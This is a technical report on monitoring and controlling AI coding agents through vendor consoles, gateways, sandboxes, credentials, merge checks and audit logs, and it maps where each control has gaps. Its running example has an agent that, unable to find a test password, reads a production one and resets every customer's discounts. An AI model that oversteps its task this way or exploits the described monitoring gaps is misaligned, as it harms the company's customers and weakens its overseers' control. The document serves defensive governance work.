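Microsoft's Agent 365 covers many kinds of agents, most of which don't write code. Microsoft (2026) announced in November that customers had registered more than 50 million agents since May. Agent 365 can copy lists of agents from other companies' platforms, including Anthropic's Claude Managed Agents, and give each agent its own identity in Entra, so administrators can apply access policies to it or revoke its access. On some platforms, Agent 365 also shows what people asked the agent to do, which tools it used and whether it succeeded. These connections are for agents that companies build on a hosted platform, so connecting Claude Managed Agents wouldn't automatically bring in Claude Code sessions from developers' laptops.

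Agent 365 receives fuller records from Copilot. On 17 November, GitHub began offering a stream of Copilot's prompts, responses and tool calls to Agent 365. According to KBY Technologies, the stream covers the cloud agents on GitHub's website, Copilot's terminal version and several code editors, including those from JetBrains. Only enterprises that create and control their users' GitHub accounts can use it.

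For agents on laptops, Microsoft relies on its Defender security software. *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* (Scalzi, 2026) describes a feature that can audit or block the actions of Claude Code, the terminal version of Codex, and Copilot's terminal version and desktop app, but Cursor isn't on the list. As of early November, the feature required a beta version of Defender, and Scalzi advises testing it on a few devices first.

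Defender gets its information through the agents' own hooks, so it may have the same gaps, such as the actions that Codex's hooks miss. The feature also seems better suited to stopping attacks than to enforcing a company's own rules. An administrator chooses between "Audit" and "Block", but Defender decides which behaviour is suspicious. A push to the company's own repository probably wouldn't count as suspicious, even if the company requires a person's approval for every push.

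#### ServiceNow's AI Control Tower

ServiceNow, which sells software for managing business processes, offers a console called AI Control Tower. Gillin (2026) reports in *ServiceNow adds AI agent controls and employee automation tools* that ServiceNow is adding more than 400 connectors for finding agents from different vendors. The company has also announced AI Passport, a signed credential that records an agent's owner, the systems it may use and the actions it may take. In a demonstration, ServiceNow limited another company's customer-service agent to refunds below $25. The agent made an $18 refund automatically, but the system rejected one for $40.

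A limit like this works only if something checks the credential before the action happens, as a refund system can. The coding agent, the operating system or a program around the agent would have to check AI Passport before each command on a laptop. ServiceNow is working with Nvidia to connect AI Passport to Nvidia's secure environment for running agents, but a developer who starts Claude Code in an ordinary terminal isn't using that environment.

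ServiceNow has also formed an alliance whose 11 members include OpenAI and AWS, according to Frontier's *ServiceNow's AI Alliance Makes Governance a Control-Plane Decision* (2026). OpenAI's membership doesn't show that Codex checks AI Passport, so a buyer should ask to see Codex refuse a command because of AI Passport.

#### The four consoles compared

The table describes how each console handled coding agents in October and November 2026.

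| Console | Agents and activity it shows | What it can enforce | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub AI Controls | A session list and audit events for Copilot, Claude and Codex on GitHub | Turning each agent on or off, plus detailed settings for Copilot | Claude Code, Codex and Cursor on laptops |
| GitLab | Audit events for actions through its MCP server | Rules for each MCP tool (beta) | Actions that bypass the MCP server |
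| Microsoft Agent 365 and Defender | Lists of agents from many platforms, with activity from some | Access policies for connected agents, and blocking of suspicious behaviour on laptops (beta) | Cursor, and a company's own rules about commands |
| ServiceNow AI Control Tower | Lists of agents and monitoring through connectors | The limits in AI Passport, where something checks them | No demonstrated control over a coding agent on a laptop |

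### Should a supplier govern its rivals' agents?

GitHub sells Copilot, which competes with Claude Code and Codex and lost ground to both in the first half of 2026. LeMagIT's *GitHub Copilot s'insère plus profondément dans la chaîne de livraison logicielle* (2026) describes GitHub as catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI while betting on agent supervision. A company that manages Claude through GitHub therefore lets one of Anthropic's competitors decide which controls are available for Claude, and that competitor can probably see how much the company uses Claude. GitLab has the same conflict of interest because it sells its own agent, GitLab Duo.

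GitHub would have little to gain from falsifying a rival's records, and its customers might notice. It could more easily favour Copilot by giving it new controls first or by making other agents harder to enable. Copilot has more controls than its rivals in GitHub's console, but that isn't good evidence of favouritism. GitHub can add settings to its own programs but can't enforce them on Claude Code running on a laptop.

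Sessions that run on GitHub allow a fairer comparison. An administrator can assign the same small task to Copilot, Claude and Codex and compare the audit events, transcripts and policies available for each. If the records for Claude are less detailed, the company can ask GitHub why and collect the missing details elsewhere before it relies on the console.

The main argument for using such a console is that it sits inside the system where teams build and deliver software. GitLab believes that control works only there, according to Futurum Group's *GitLab's Salvo in the Agent Control Plane Race*. The same approvals and rules can apply to agents and people, and the system can block an action as it happens. A separate dashboard that only receives logs can show a bad merge only afterwards. GitLab has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is right about changes to shared code, which have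 to reach the code host whichever agent wrote them.

The argument is much weaker for anything that happens earlier. A company that relied only on GitHub or GitLab might have no record of an agent reading a password from `.env` or trying to delete a table of invoices.

For agents that already run on GitHub, the practical gain from using its console probably outweighs the conflict of interest. GitHub hosts those sessions anyway, so avoiding the console wouldn't make the company less dependent on GitHub. The company can limit that dependence by streaming the audit log to its own SIEM, so that it keeps the history if it later leaves GitHub. It can also put its most important restrictions in merge rules that apply to every contributor, because those rules give GitHub little opportunity to favour its own agent.

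## Which controls can be shared because they sit outside the tools?

A merge rule on GitHub covers every coding agent because GitHub checks the change regardless of which product wrote it. A company can place shared controls at four other points: a gateway in front of the AI models, a gateway in front of MCP servers, the developer's computer, and the systems that issue and check credentials. At each point, an administrator writes a rule once instead of translating it into four policy languages. But each point covers only part of what an agent does, and some agents never pass through it.

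### The model gateway

A model gateway is a server that a company runs between its coding tools and the AI models. Anthropic's *Run Claude Code through a gateway* describes two kinds of credential. Each developer has one that the gateway issued, and the gateway holds the company's credential for the model provider, so no laptop needs a copy. A request then takes four steps:

1. The agent sends the conversation so far to the gateway, along with the developer's credential.
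2. The gateway checks the credential and applies the company's rules, such as which models the developer may use and how much they may spend.
3. The gateway forwards the request to the provider with the company's credential.
4. The response comes back through the gateway to the laptop, where the agent carries out any tool requests it contains.

The gateway can therefore inspect a command before the laptop runs it. It can't detect whether the developer refused the command or what the command did. The result reaches the gateway only if the agent includes it in the next request to the model, and then only as the text the command printed.

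Gateways also differ in what they store. Anthropic's *LLM gateway* lists logging every model request as one use of other companies' gateways, while Anthropic's own gateway stores no prompts or responses.

Sessions in a vendor's cloud, personal subscriptions and models that run on a laptop don't normally go through a company's gateway. Some traffic from covered sessions also bypasses the gateway. Claude Code contacts Anthropic directly for updates, and Anthropic notes that the availability check for its fast mode never appears in gateway logs.

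A company can require Claude Code to use its gateway by putting the gateway's address in a managed settings file and setting `allowedProviders` to `["customEndpoint"]`. From version 2.1.285, Claude Code then refuses any session that points elsewhere. This also stops Cowork sessions that use a claude.ai login on that computer, even if the administrator meant to restrict only the terminal. Device settings affect only the programs that read them, and *Microsoft Intune*, from the documentation for the gateway project agentgateway, says companies also need network rules if all traffic must use the gateway.

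Evidence that one gateway can serve several products comes mostly from companies that sell gateways. Databricks, for example, announced on 11 November 2026 that its gateway worked with Copilot in VS Code and with Codex on a ChatGPT subscription. A buyer can test such a claim by running one session on each surface and checking that its requests appear in the gateway's log. Anthropic supports only Claude models in Claude Code, whichever gateway a company uses.

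#### Cursor's route to a gateway

Claude Code sends its requests from the laptop to the company's gateway, but Cursor's editor sends its requests to Cursor's servers first. Those servers build the final request and send it to the gateway, so Cursor still receives the prompts. A reply on Cursor's behalf in the forum thread *Can we get Cursor Server egress IP ranges* describes this route as intentional. Cursor's servers don't have fixed addresses, so the company can't limit gateway access to a list of known addresses and has to rely on a strong key.

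A gateway for Cursor must also be reachable from the internet, according to LiteLLM's *Cursor Integration*. Anthropic's gateway normally has to be on a private address, because it can deliver settings that run commands on developers' computers. A company that wants one gateway for both products would need it to support both kinds of access.

Gateway vendors disagree about how much of Cursor's traffic they can see. LiteLLM reports that Cursor's agent mode works through its gateway from LiteLLM version 1.97.0, while Merge's *Cursor* says that agent mode doesn't support custom keys. Vercel warns that code completions never reach its gateway and that some agent requests may not either. These pages may describe different versions of Cursor. The traffic a gateway receives can also depend on the plan, and LiteLLM says that some builds no longer show the setting for a custom address.

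Cursor's *Network Configuration* warns that gateways can cause delays, rate limits and compatibility problems, and recommends hooks instead. The gateway route also depends on developers using their own API keys. Enterprise administrators can forbid this, which would presumably disable the route. An older version of the page adds that Cursor's promise that model providers won't retain data doesn't apply to requests made with a customer's own key. The newer version omits that sentence without saying whether the rule has changed, so a company should ask Cursor before it routes any traffic through a gateway.

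Some companies inspect all their web traffic at the edge of the network, which could cover Cursor without a gateway. However, Cursor says this inspection often causes timeouts and errors in its agents, and recommends turning it off for Cursor's domains. If a company does so, its data-loss scanner can no longer read what Cursor sends.

### Which settings does Claude Code receive through a gateway?

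An April 2026 copy of Anthropic's *Configure server-managed settings (public beta)* states that settings from the admin console are unavailable to developers who connect through a gateway. In June, Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude apps gateway for Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud* (2026) announced a gateway that enforces policy centrally. The April limit still applies to the console's settings, but Anthropic's own gateway can now deliver a separate set that replaces them.

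The table gives the default behaviour described in Anthropic's documentation of late 2026.

| How Claude Code connects | Remote settings it receives | If they can't load at startup |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to Anthropic, with a Team or Enterprise login | The admin console's | Uses the saved copy, or starts without them |
| Through the Claude apps gateway | The gateway's | Exits after about ten seconds |
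| Through another gateway, with its address set in the developer's shell | None | Not applicable. Device policy or a local file still applies |

If a company sets another gateway's address in a managed file instead of the shell, it is less certain whether Claude Code will fetch the console's settings, because it makes that check before applying the file's variables. From version 2.1.248, the `claude doctor` command reports whether the fetch succeeded, failed or didn't happen, and why.

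Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway* says the gateway can deliver different settings to different groups of developers. Anthropic's documentation is inconsistent about whether the console can do this too. One page says the console's settings apply to everyone, while the page on managed settings says Enterprise customers can give each group its own configuration.

#### What changes when a company adds the gateway

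Claude Code ranks settings from the gateway, like those from the console, above settings on the device. A gateway policy that only limits which models people can choose can therefore switch off the laptop's ban on reading `.env` files, as a single console setting did in the earlier example.

The gateway can also leave gaps in a company's records. After a developer signs in through it, Claude Code sends telemetry to the gateway instead of a collector configured on the laptop, unless the company's policy names that collector. If the gateway has no forwarding destination, it accepts the data but discards it. With one, it forwards only metrics by default. Dana's commit was connected to a Claude Code session by a log event, which the investigator would not have had if the company had added the gateway without turning on log forwarding.

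Companies that rely on Anthropic's Compliance API would probably lose transcripts as well, because signing in through the gateway replaces the Team or Enterprise login. They can collect prompts through telemetry instead if they turn on both content capture and log forwarding.

Build jobs need separate arrangements because a person has to approve each gateway sign-in in a browser. Anthropic advises connecting these jobs directly to the model provider and leaving the gateway's login settings off build machines. Otherwise, a job that uses an API key will exit when it starts.

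Claude's desktop app also receives less of the policy than the terminal. Its Cowork and Chat sessions get lists of models, disabled tools and permitted network destinations from the gateway, but not hooks or detailed command rules. If the laptop has its own managed settings, Claude Code ignores the list of network destinations in these sessions unless the company sets `parentSettingsBehavior` to "merge". Nothing warns the administrator that the restriction is missing.

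### The MCP gateway

An MCP gateway sits between agents and the tools they use. Each agent connects to it as though it were a single MCP server. When an agent requests a list of available tools, the gateway returns those from the servers the company has approved. When the agent calls a tool, the gateway can check who is calling, forward the request to the real server and return the result. It can also record the tool's name, inputs and output.

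LiteLLM's documentation shows Cursor connected this way, through one entry in `mcp.json` that contains the gateway's address and a key. The credentials for the real servers can stay at the gateway, but the gateway's key is now a secret in a configuration file, where a scanner or a thief might find it.

This arrangement could simplify the earlier rule that agents may use only two MCP servers. The company would put the gateway's address in each product's allowlist and keep the list of two servers at the gateway. Adding a third server would then take one change instead of four.

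Cursor's allowlist can express the two-server rule exactly if its entries are specific. Cursor's *Model and Integration Management* explains that the list matches a remote server's web address, or the full command that starts a local one, so a harmless-looking name isn't enough for a server to be allowed. A broad pattern is weaker because it can match many servers. For instance, `https://*.acme.com/*` allows every server on every subdomain of acme.com.

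An MCP gateway can't detect when an agent reads a local file or runs a shell command. It also misses connectors that a vendor runs from its own cloud, and MCP servers that run on the laptop unless the company moves them behind the gateway. Agents in a vendor's cloud may be unable to reach the gateway. Cursor's Cloud Agents, for example, can't use resources behind a company's firewall, where the gateway would probably be. For Copilot's cloud agent, the company would have to add the gateway's address to the settings of each repository or custom agent.

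Cursor can impose its own network limits on the local servers that remain. An administrator can allow each server to connect anywhere, only to listed destinations, or nowhere. These limits apply only in Cursor, so the same server could still connect freely when another product starts it.

Putting several servers behind one address also makes the products' own controls less precise. If the company has banned a risky server in Claude Code by its address and someone later adds that server to the gateway, the ban no longer matches, because Claude Code connects only to the gateway's address. The products' records would also name the gateway, so an investigator would need the gateway's log to find out which server handled a call.

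### The developer's computer

Programs have to go through the operating system to open files or network connections, and the operating system can block them. A sandbox uses this to limit a program and everything it starts. *Sandboxing*, from the documentation for Zed, a code editor with its own agent, points out that these limits don't depend on the agent following instructions.

Claude Code, Codex and Cursor each have a sandbox, but an administrator has to configure each one separately. A company can instead put a shared sandbox around the agents by starting each one in the same kind of container, an isolated environment that holds only the project folder and can reach only approved addresses. If an agent runs a Python script that tries to open an SSH key, the script gets an error because the key isn't in the container, whichever product the company is using.

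NVIDIA recommends stopping agents from writing to sensitive paths outside the project even when the developer approves the action, and blocking all writes to agents' configuration files. The second measure would also prevent one vendor's agent from loosening another's settings.

Monitoring software on the computer can record the actions the sandbox allows. It typically logs which programs started, what started each one, and which files and network addresses they used. If it also records deletions, it could list the 200 deleted files missing from the transcript in the earlier example.

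The monitor records actions but not the reasons for them. It can show that Claude Code started a Python script that connected to a database, but not what the developer had asked for. If the connection is encrypted, it may not show what the script sent either.

A laptop's controls don't cover cloud agents, and a company usually can't install monitoring on a developer's own computer. Agents that run on the laptop are subject to its firewall, but they can also use its private connections. Cursor's agents, for example, inherit the machine's VPN access, so they may be able to reach any internal system the developer can.

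A container can hide the company's policy from the agent. On Linux, Claude Code reads its managed settings from `/etc/claude-code/`, but a container has its own `/etc` folder. The administrator therefore has to include the policy file in the container's image, or Claude Code may start without it. Cowork has the same problem in a full virtual machine.

Claude Code's own sandbox may not work normally inside another one. Anthropic provides a setting for this case, `enableWeakerNestedSandbox`, but lists it among the options that weaken isolation. A company that needs the setting should make sure the outer container enforces the restrictions it cares about, such as the ban on reading secret files.

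### Credentials and identity

An agent needs a credential to change something in a protected database, cloud account or code repository. The service checks the credential and the account's permissions, then performs or refuses the action. A database won't let a read-only account change a record, whether the request comes from Claude Code, Cursor or a script that a person wrote.

Credentials don't control actions that don require them, such as deleting files in a project folder. They also can't show why an agent did something, and they often can't show that an agent did it. Anthropic warns that a sign-in to its gateway identifies the developer who approved it but can't prove which program is using it. If an agent uses Dana's database account, the database log records Dana as the user.

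Giving agents their own accounts solves part of this problem. The company can restrict an agent's account without restricting the developer, and can tell the two apart in the log. Cursor offers service accounts for automated work on its Enterprise plan. On a laptop, a separate account helps only if the agent can't also read the developer's credentials.

Short-lived credentials limit the damage from a leak. Tokens from Anthropic's gateway last one hour by default. If an agent writes a token to a log at 10:00, the token should stop working by 11:00, whereas a password that the company changes every 90 days could remain usable for months. A departing employee's token should also expire within an hour, because the gateway can't renew it after the administrator disables the person's account.

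Cloud agents can use short-lived credentials too. According to Tech Dev Notes, Cursor's documentation described in September 2026 how an agent's machine can create identity tokens. The machine can present a token to a service that accepts it, so no permanent password has to be stored on the machine. GitHub advises companies that run its cloud agent on their own machines to use a fresh machine for each job, so that one session's credentials aren't available to the next.

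Another approach keeps the real credential away from the agent. A model gateway does this with the provider's key. Claude Code's sandbox can do something similar by giving commands a placeholder, which its network proxy replaces with the real value for chosen destinations. An administrator would have to test whether this works for a database connection, because the proxy may be unable to make the replacement in that traffic.

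### The repository and its merge checks

An agent can edit code freely on a laptop, but the change must reach the repository to become part of the shared product. The agent or developer pushes it to a branch and opens a pull request. GitHub can then run tests, scan the change for secrets and known weaknesses, and block the merge until the required reviewers approve it. A file called `CODEOWNERS` specifies who must review changes to particular parts of the code, such as the payment system.

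GitHub treats the person who started an agent's session as a co-author of its work. A company that wants an independent check should therefore require approval from someone else. GitHub also advises against exempting agents from any test or rule that applies to people.

The merge check covers the lines that changed, but not the files the agent read or the commands it ran while writing them. If an agent read a production password and left it out of the commit, the pull request would look normal. If it included the password, a scanner might block the merge, but the password would already be on GitHub, so the company would still need to replace it.

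Merge checks also come too late to prevent anything that automated jobs can do with an unmerged branch. GitHub can run a project's tests as soon as someone pushes a change. A company can reduce this risk by giving production credentials only to jobs that run after the merge.

These checks provide less protection when reviewers are short of time. GitHub says agents are already among the top contributors by number of pull requests in many organisations. If a company goes from 200 pull requests a week to 400 and each takes 15 minutes to review, reviewers need 100 hours a week instead of 50. Without that time, they may approve changes they have barely read, and GitHub will count those approvals like any others.

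### One production credential, five control points

Suppose Dana asks an agent to reset customers' discounts in the test database. The agent can't find the test password, so it reads the production password from `.env.production`, writes a Python script and runs it. The script sets every real customer's discount to zero. According to Cursor's *Agent Security*, reading files needs no approval by default, so an agent in Cursor could have read the password without asking.

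| Control point | Could it stop the change? | What could it record? |
|---|---|---|
| Model gateway | Possibly, if it inspects requests and responses | The script, and any file contents and results sent to the model |
| MCP gateway | No, because the agent ran a script | Nothing |
| Developer's computer | Yes, by hiding the password file or blocking the connection | The script starting and connecting to the database |
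| Credentials | Yes, if the account can't change discounts or the password isn't on the laptop | The change, the account and the laptop's address, in the database's log |
| Repository | No, because the agent made no commit | Nothing |

The model gateway could intervene at two points. The agent sends the contents of `.env.production` to the model after reading the file, so a gateway that recognises passwords could refuse to forward the request. It could also block the response containing the call to run the script, but it would have to recognise that the script was dangerous and collect the whole response before passing it on, which would slow every session. A gateway that checks only budgets and model names would forward both the request and the response.

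The computer and the database can stop the change without analyzing the script. A sandbox can block connections to the production database, and the database can reject the update if the account is read-only. If neither stops the change, their records can together help identify its source. The database's log might show an update from the laptop's address at 14:32:08, under an account that the billing software also uses. The monitor on the laptop might show that a script started by the agent connected to the database one second earlier. An investigator could then be fairly confident that the agent made the change.

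The repository could stop this change if the company allowed production data to change only through reviewed code. Dana's agent would write the update as a file and open a pull request, and a reviewer could notice that it applied to every customer. After approval, a deployment job would run the update with a password not stored on any laptop. If agents could reach the database only through an MCP server behind the gateway, the gateway could also refuse any tool that changes data. Both arrangements depend on removing the production password from developers' computers.

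### Should a check run inside the agent or outside it?

The computer and the database in Dana's example check the action from outside the agent. Other products run the check in the same process as the agent, meaning the same running program with the same memory. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is a weakness of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which provides policies, approvals and audit records for agents. The paper quotes the toolkit's own description, "application-level governance, not OS kernel-level isolation".

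Zou and colleagues propose a separate layer that every input, stored memory and action must pass through, backed by the operating system's own controls. They give two main reasons. If the agent and its policy check share a process, a fault or attack that takes control of the agent may also affect the check. Checking a tool's inputs also can't guarantee what the tool will do, because the tool can start another program that takes further actions.

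The paper supports this proposal with a design, a security analysis and a comparison of existing systems, but none of these measures how many attacks the new layer would stop. Its case for where to put a check is therefore stronger than its case for its own product.

Hooks in coding tools fall between the two designs. A hook usually runs as a separate program, so it doesn't share the agent's memory, but the agent has to call it and act on its result. An operating system, by contrast, checks a file request whether or not the agent calls for a check. Cursor's *LLM Safety and Controls* groups hooks with sandboxes as hard boundaries because they don't rely on the model's judgement. But a hook still relies on the coding tool working correctly and, in Cursor, on someone having set `failClosed`.

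The main objection to outside checks is that they often lack the context to make a good decision. *Agentic Software Engineering*, an online guide, used to recommend monitoring agents through model gateways. It now prefers hooks, on the grounds that gateways lost all visibility once agents began to edit local files and use MCP servers. This overstates the problem, because a gateway still receives tool requests and any results the agent sends to the model. But a hook can inspect an action just before the agent takes it, along with details such as the working folder and permission mode.

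Zou and colleagues accept much of this reply. They point out that a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output breaks no operating-system rule, because the operating system treats it as ordinary data. They therefore propose a layer that would check the meaning of an agent's actions as well as its access to files and networks.

In Dana's case, a hook that kept her original request could compare it with the command. If she had asked for the test database and the command named the production one, the hook could stop the command and give the reason. The database can't make this check because it has no record of which one she meant. But if the server's name appeared only inside the script, the hook would receive little more than `python reset_discounts.py` and might let it run.

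A company with time for only one of these measures should start with a read-only database account, because it applies to every product and script. Hooks are more useful for actions that are right in one task and wrong in another, where a fixed ban would interfere with ordinary work.

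## What would a common inventory, policy and audit layer need?

A company can stop agents from changing customers' discounts by giving them a read-only database account. It may still struggle to show an auditor that the restriction was in place last March, or that it applied to every agent. A common layer would supply that proof by keeping an inventory of agents, producing each product's settings from one set of rules, and storing the records together. The vendors' controls and the checks outside the tools would still block prohibited actions.

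### Who needs proof, and of what?

| Who asks | Typical question | What answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Security investigator | Which agent ran this command, and who allowed it? | Records of actions and decisions |
| Auditor | Did the ban on reading secrets work all year, including after updates? | Dated rules and test results, with a sample of sessions |
| Regulator | Who oversaw the system, and where are its logs? | Named overseers, records of what they did, and logs for the required period |

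The audits that come up most often are for SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001. In a SOC 2 audit, an independent accountant examines a service company's controls. The fuller Type 2 audit covers how those controls worked over several months, so a screenshot of today's settings isn't enough. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, requires a documented AI policy and whatever operational controls the company selects, but Kainan and Hershman point out that it doesn't specify a log of agent sessions. The company therefore largely decides what it will be audited against. If it commits in its policy to recording every agent session, an auditor can fail it for recording 90%.

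The AI verification standard from the security organisation OWASP, which Kainan and Hershman quote, calls for audit logs with the approver's identity, the time, the action's parameters and the outcome of the decision. Claude Code's "config" label would not meet this requirement, because it can hide whether a person or a company rule allowed a command.

Proving human oversight also takes detailed records. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* argues that an organisational chart shows very little, and recommends recording who the reviewer is, what they may decide, what triggers a review, where problems are escalated, and what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

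### When do the EU AI Act's logging duties apply?

The EU's AI Act applies its logging duties to "high-risk" systems, which must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12*. The companies that provide these systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Other laws, especially data-protection law, can require a different period in both cases.

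None of these duties applies yet. The European Union changed the dates in 2026, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* reflects the change:

- From 2 December 2027, they apply to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment.
- From 2 August 2028, they apply to high-risk AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

Older guidance often gives August 2026 instead. A system on the market before its date is subject to the rules only if its design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

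Ordinary coding assistance is usually not a high-risk use, because Annex III doesn't list writing software. Kainan and Hershman note that when a company uses an agent to write code for a high-risk product, the duties don't automatically extend to the development tool. An employer is most likely to end up with a high-risk use by having AI judge developers' performance from their agent records.

Companies that sell software in the EU have a more immediate reason to keep good records. Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of products with digital elements to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents. The Act doesn't specify an agent log either, but a manufacturer that can trace a vulnerability to a session will find it easier to explain.

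Six months is still a useful benchmark for log retention, and some vendors' records cover much less. As of May 2026, OpenAI kept Codex's compliance logs for up to 30 days. GitHub's interface for Copilot sessions goes back 48 hours, while Anthropic keeps captured Claude Code transcripts for six years by default. A common layer has to copy the short-lived records before they become unavailable, then apply the company's own retention period to all the records.

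### One source for every rule

A company can share a rule between products in two ways. It can use a compiler to translate the rule into each product's settings before a session starts, or a hook in each product can send every proposed action to a shared policy engine and wait for an answer. One such engine, Open Policy Agent, compares the structured data it receives with the company's rules and returns a decision, which the hook must then enforce.

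The shared engine applies a rule the same way in every tool, but only to actions that the hooks catch. Compiled settings can use each product's stronger controls, such as sandboxes, and they keep working if the engine is down. It makes sense to compile the essential bans and use the engine for rules that depend on context.

The source should describe the result the company wants and leave the settings to the compiler. A rule about secrets might look like this:

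```yaml
id: SEC-01
version: 7
outcome: Agents cannot read .env files or SSH keys
applies_to: all products and surfaces
test_routes: [file reader, shell command, Python script]
if_unsupported: report an error
exceptions: require an owner and an end date
```

The compiler would produce the `Read` bans and sandbox settings described earlier for Claude Code, and `deny_read` for Codex. Copilot has no documented setting for this rule, so the compiler should report an error. If it silently produced an empty file instead, the administrator might see four successful deployments and assume all four products enforced the rule. After an error, the company can keep the secrets off the laptop, block Copilot there, or accept the risk with a named owner and an end date.

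#### Conformance tests

A conformance test checks whether a rule holds in a particular product, version and surface. To test SEC-01, a script on a spare laptop could:

1. Create a dummy `.env` file that contains a unique phrase.
2. Ask the agent to read an ordinary file, to confirm that it works at all.
3. Ask it to read the dummy file by each route in the rule.
4. Search the agent's replies and the company's logs for the phrase.
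5. Check that a record of each refusal reached the log store.

The script also has to distinguish a refusal by the model from a block by the product. If the model refuses to open the file, the test is inconclusive, because the model might comply if the request were worded differently. The test should therefore specify an exact command, such as `cat .env`, and check for the error that the control produces.

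Letting the agent find its own route is less informative than it seems. If 20 independent attempts all fail, a route that works about 14% of the time could still exist, since it would fail 20 times in a row about 5% of the time (0.86^20). Tests of named routes give clearer answers, although they can't rule out a route nobody has thought of.

Each result should go into the record with the versions of the rule and the product:

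```json
{
  "rule": "SEC-01",
  "rule_version": 7,
  "product": "Codex",
  "product_version": "(installed version)",
  "surface": "terminal, native Windows",
  "route": "Python script",
  "expected": "blocked",
  "observed": "file read",
  "tested_at": "2026-12-04T02:10:00Z"
}
```

Given this invented result, the company should hold back the Windows version or keep secrets off those machines. It should run the tests again before each update reaches most developers and after every change to the rules. The tests show that the settings work on the test laptop, while the inventory's record of the policy in force shows which other computers have those settings.

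### Turning logs into evidence

A log that is useful to the engineer who wrote it may not convince anyone else. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes producing evidence for auditors, regulators and incident responders from the start, and rejects "logging tagged for compliance". Each decision would create a structured record that someone could use to reconstruct it later, even if other records were missing.

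For coding agents, such a record needs fixed fields for the person, product, version, surface and session, and for the action, its target and its result. It also needs fields for the rule that applied, the rule's version, and whether a person, a setting or a model made the decision. When a product doesn't supply a value, the field should contain "not reported" instead of a blank.

#### Completeness

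The layer can check for missing records by running one harmless session on each surface every morning. If records from Cursor's 06:00 session haven't reached the store by 06:30, something between Cursor and the store is broken. Gaps in event numbers can reveal smaller losses, as long as the check allows for products that restart their numbering.

The layer has to compare the list of active agents with the time of each agent's last log to detect that one developer's laptop has stopped reporting, which a test session won't reveal. An agent needs attention if the laptop's monitor detected it running yesterday but its last log arrived in October.

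#### Tamper evidence

Companies can make changes to stored records detectable with a hash, a short code computed from a piece of data that changes if the data changes. A hash chain works like this:

```text
code 1 = hash(record 1)
code 2 = hash(code 1 + record 2)
code 3 = hash(code 2 + record 3)
```

If someone edits record 1, code 1 no longer matches, and neither do the codes after it. But a person who controls the whole store can recompute every code or delete the newest records. To guard against this, the layer can send the latest code and the number of records to a separate system every few minutes. An auditor can then compare those values with the store.

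None of this helps if a record was false when it arrived, or never arrived. Kainan and Hershman similarly point out that a valid digital signature shows who produced a file and that nobody has changed it since, but that the file may still leave out a session.

#### Independent storage

The people and agents whose actions are in the log shouldn't be able to change it. Kainan and Hershman recommend keeping the log store and the signing key out of reach of any tool an agent can call. In practice, the store needs its own cloud account, with administrators who don't manage the coding tools.

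A vendor's promise that its log files can't be changed doesn't cover the copies a company downloads. Since December 2025, OpenAI has exported compliance data, including Codex usage logs, as "immutable" files, according to OpenAI's *New tools for ChatGPT Enterprise*. Once a company downloads a file to an ordinary folder, anyone with access to the folder can edit that copy. The company should record the file's hash on arrival and store it in a place that allows additions but not changes.

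### One way to suspend access everywhere

Suppose a monitor shows that an agent on Dana's laptop is uploading customer records. The security team may not know which product is responsible, or whether Dana started the upload. The team needs one command that stops every agent acting for her, because stopping them from four separate consoles could take longer than the upload.

| Action | What it stops | What may continue |
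|---|---|---|
| Revoke database, cloud and GitHub credentials | New access to those systems with those credentials | The upload of data already on the laptop |
| Disconnect the laptop from the network | Uploads from the laptop and local agents that need an online model | Sessions in vendors' clouds |
| Disable Dana's sign-in account | New sign-ins with her work account | Existing sessions, API keys and personal accounts |
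| Cancel cloud sessions and revoke API keys | Agents running in vendors' clouds or build systems | Anything under an account the company doesn't know about |

The common layer should start all four actions at once and list each as confirmed, failed or unknown. It shouldn't list an action as confirmed just because the request was sent. For Codex, OpenAI's compliance records can show who revoked an access token. When the action is to disconnect a laptop, the management software should report that the block took effect. If the laptop was already offline, the result remains unknown.

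Changing the agents' settings would be too slow for an emergency, because Claude Code and Copilot can take about an hour to pick up a new policy. Agents can also keep working after an account is disabled, because a token from Anthropic's gateway lasts an hour by default. A company can measure the delay by running an agent on each surface under a test account, suspending the account and noting the time of the last successful action.

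When the company needs to suspend a tool, for example after someone compromises an MCP server, the layer should use the inventory to find every agent connected to that server and remove the server's credentials. In Kainan and Hershman's design, a user can search for a named server, model or tool to find the sessions that used it and the commits those sessions affected. The company would then know which code to check once the immediate danger had passed.

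An attacker who gained control of this command could stop all development, so suspending the whole company should require two people. The team also needs to save the laptop's transcripts and temporary files before anyone wipes it, and to give Dana a quick way to appeal if the alert was wrong.

Stopping everything is often more than the situation requires. Tallam lists six interventions that fall between allowing and denying an action: pause it, escalate it to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the action, defer it until a condition holds, or roll it back. If an agent has only pushed to the wrong branch, the company could remove its permission to push and let the session continue.

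### Three research designs

Current products cover parts of this layer. Three papers from 2026 describe possible fuller versions, which differ mainly in when they check an agent's work.

#### One decision, enforced in several places

Tallam divides the work among five "planes". A reasoning plane decides whether an action is acceptable. The network, identity, endpoint and data planes then enforce that decision with the company's existing controls, and one record links the decision to what each plane did. An action goes ahead only if every relevant plane confirms it. At present, a firewall and a database may each approve part of an action without information about the rest.

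The design also limits what an agent gains when another agent hands it work. Suppose Dana starts an agent, which starts a subagent:

| | Read billing data | Change billing data | Deploy code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent | Yes | Yes | No |
| Subagent's own permissions | Yes | No | Yes |
| What the subagent may do for Dana | Yes | No | No |

The subagent may do only what every person and agent in the chain may do. It can't deploy code for Dana because the agent between them lacks that permission, even though Dana and the subagent both have it.

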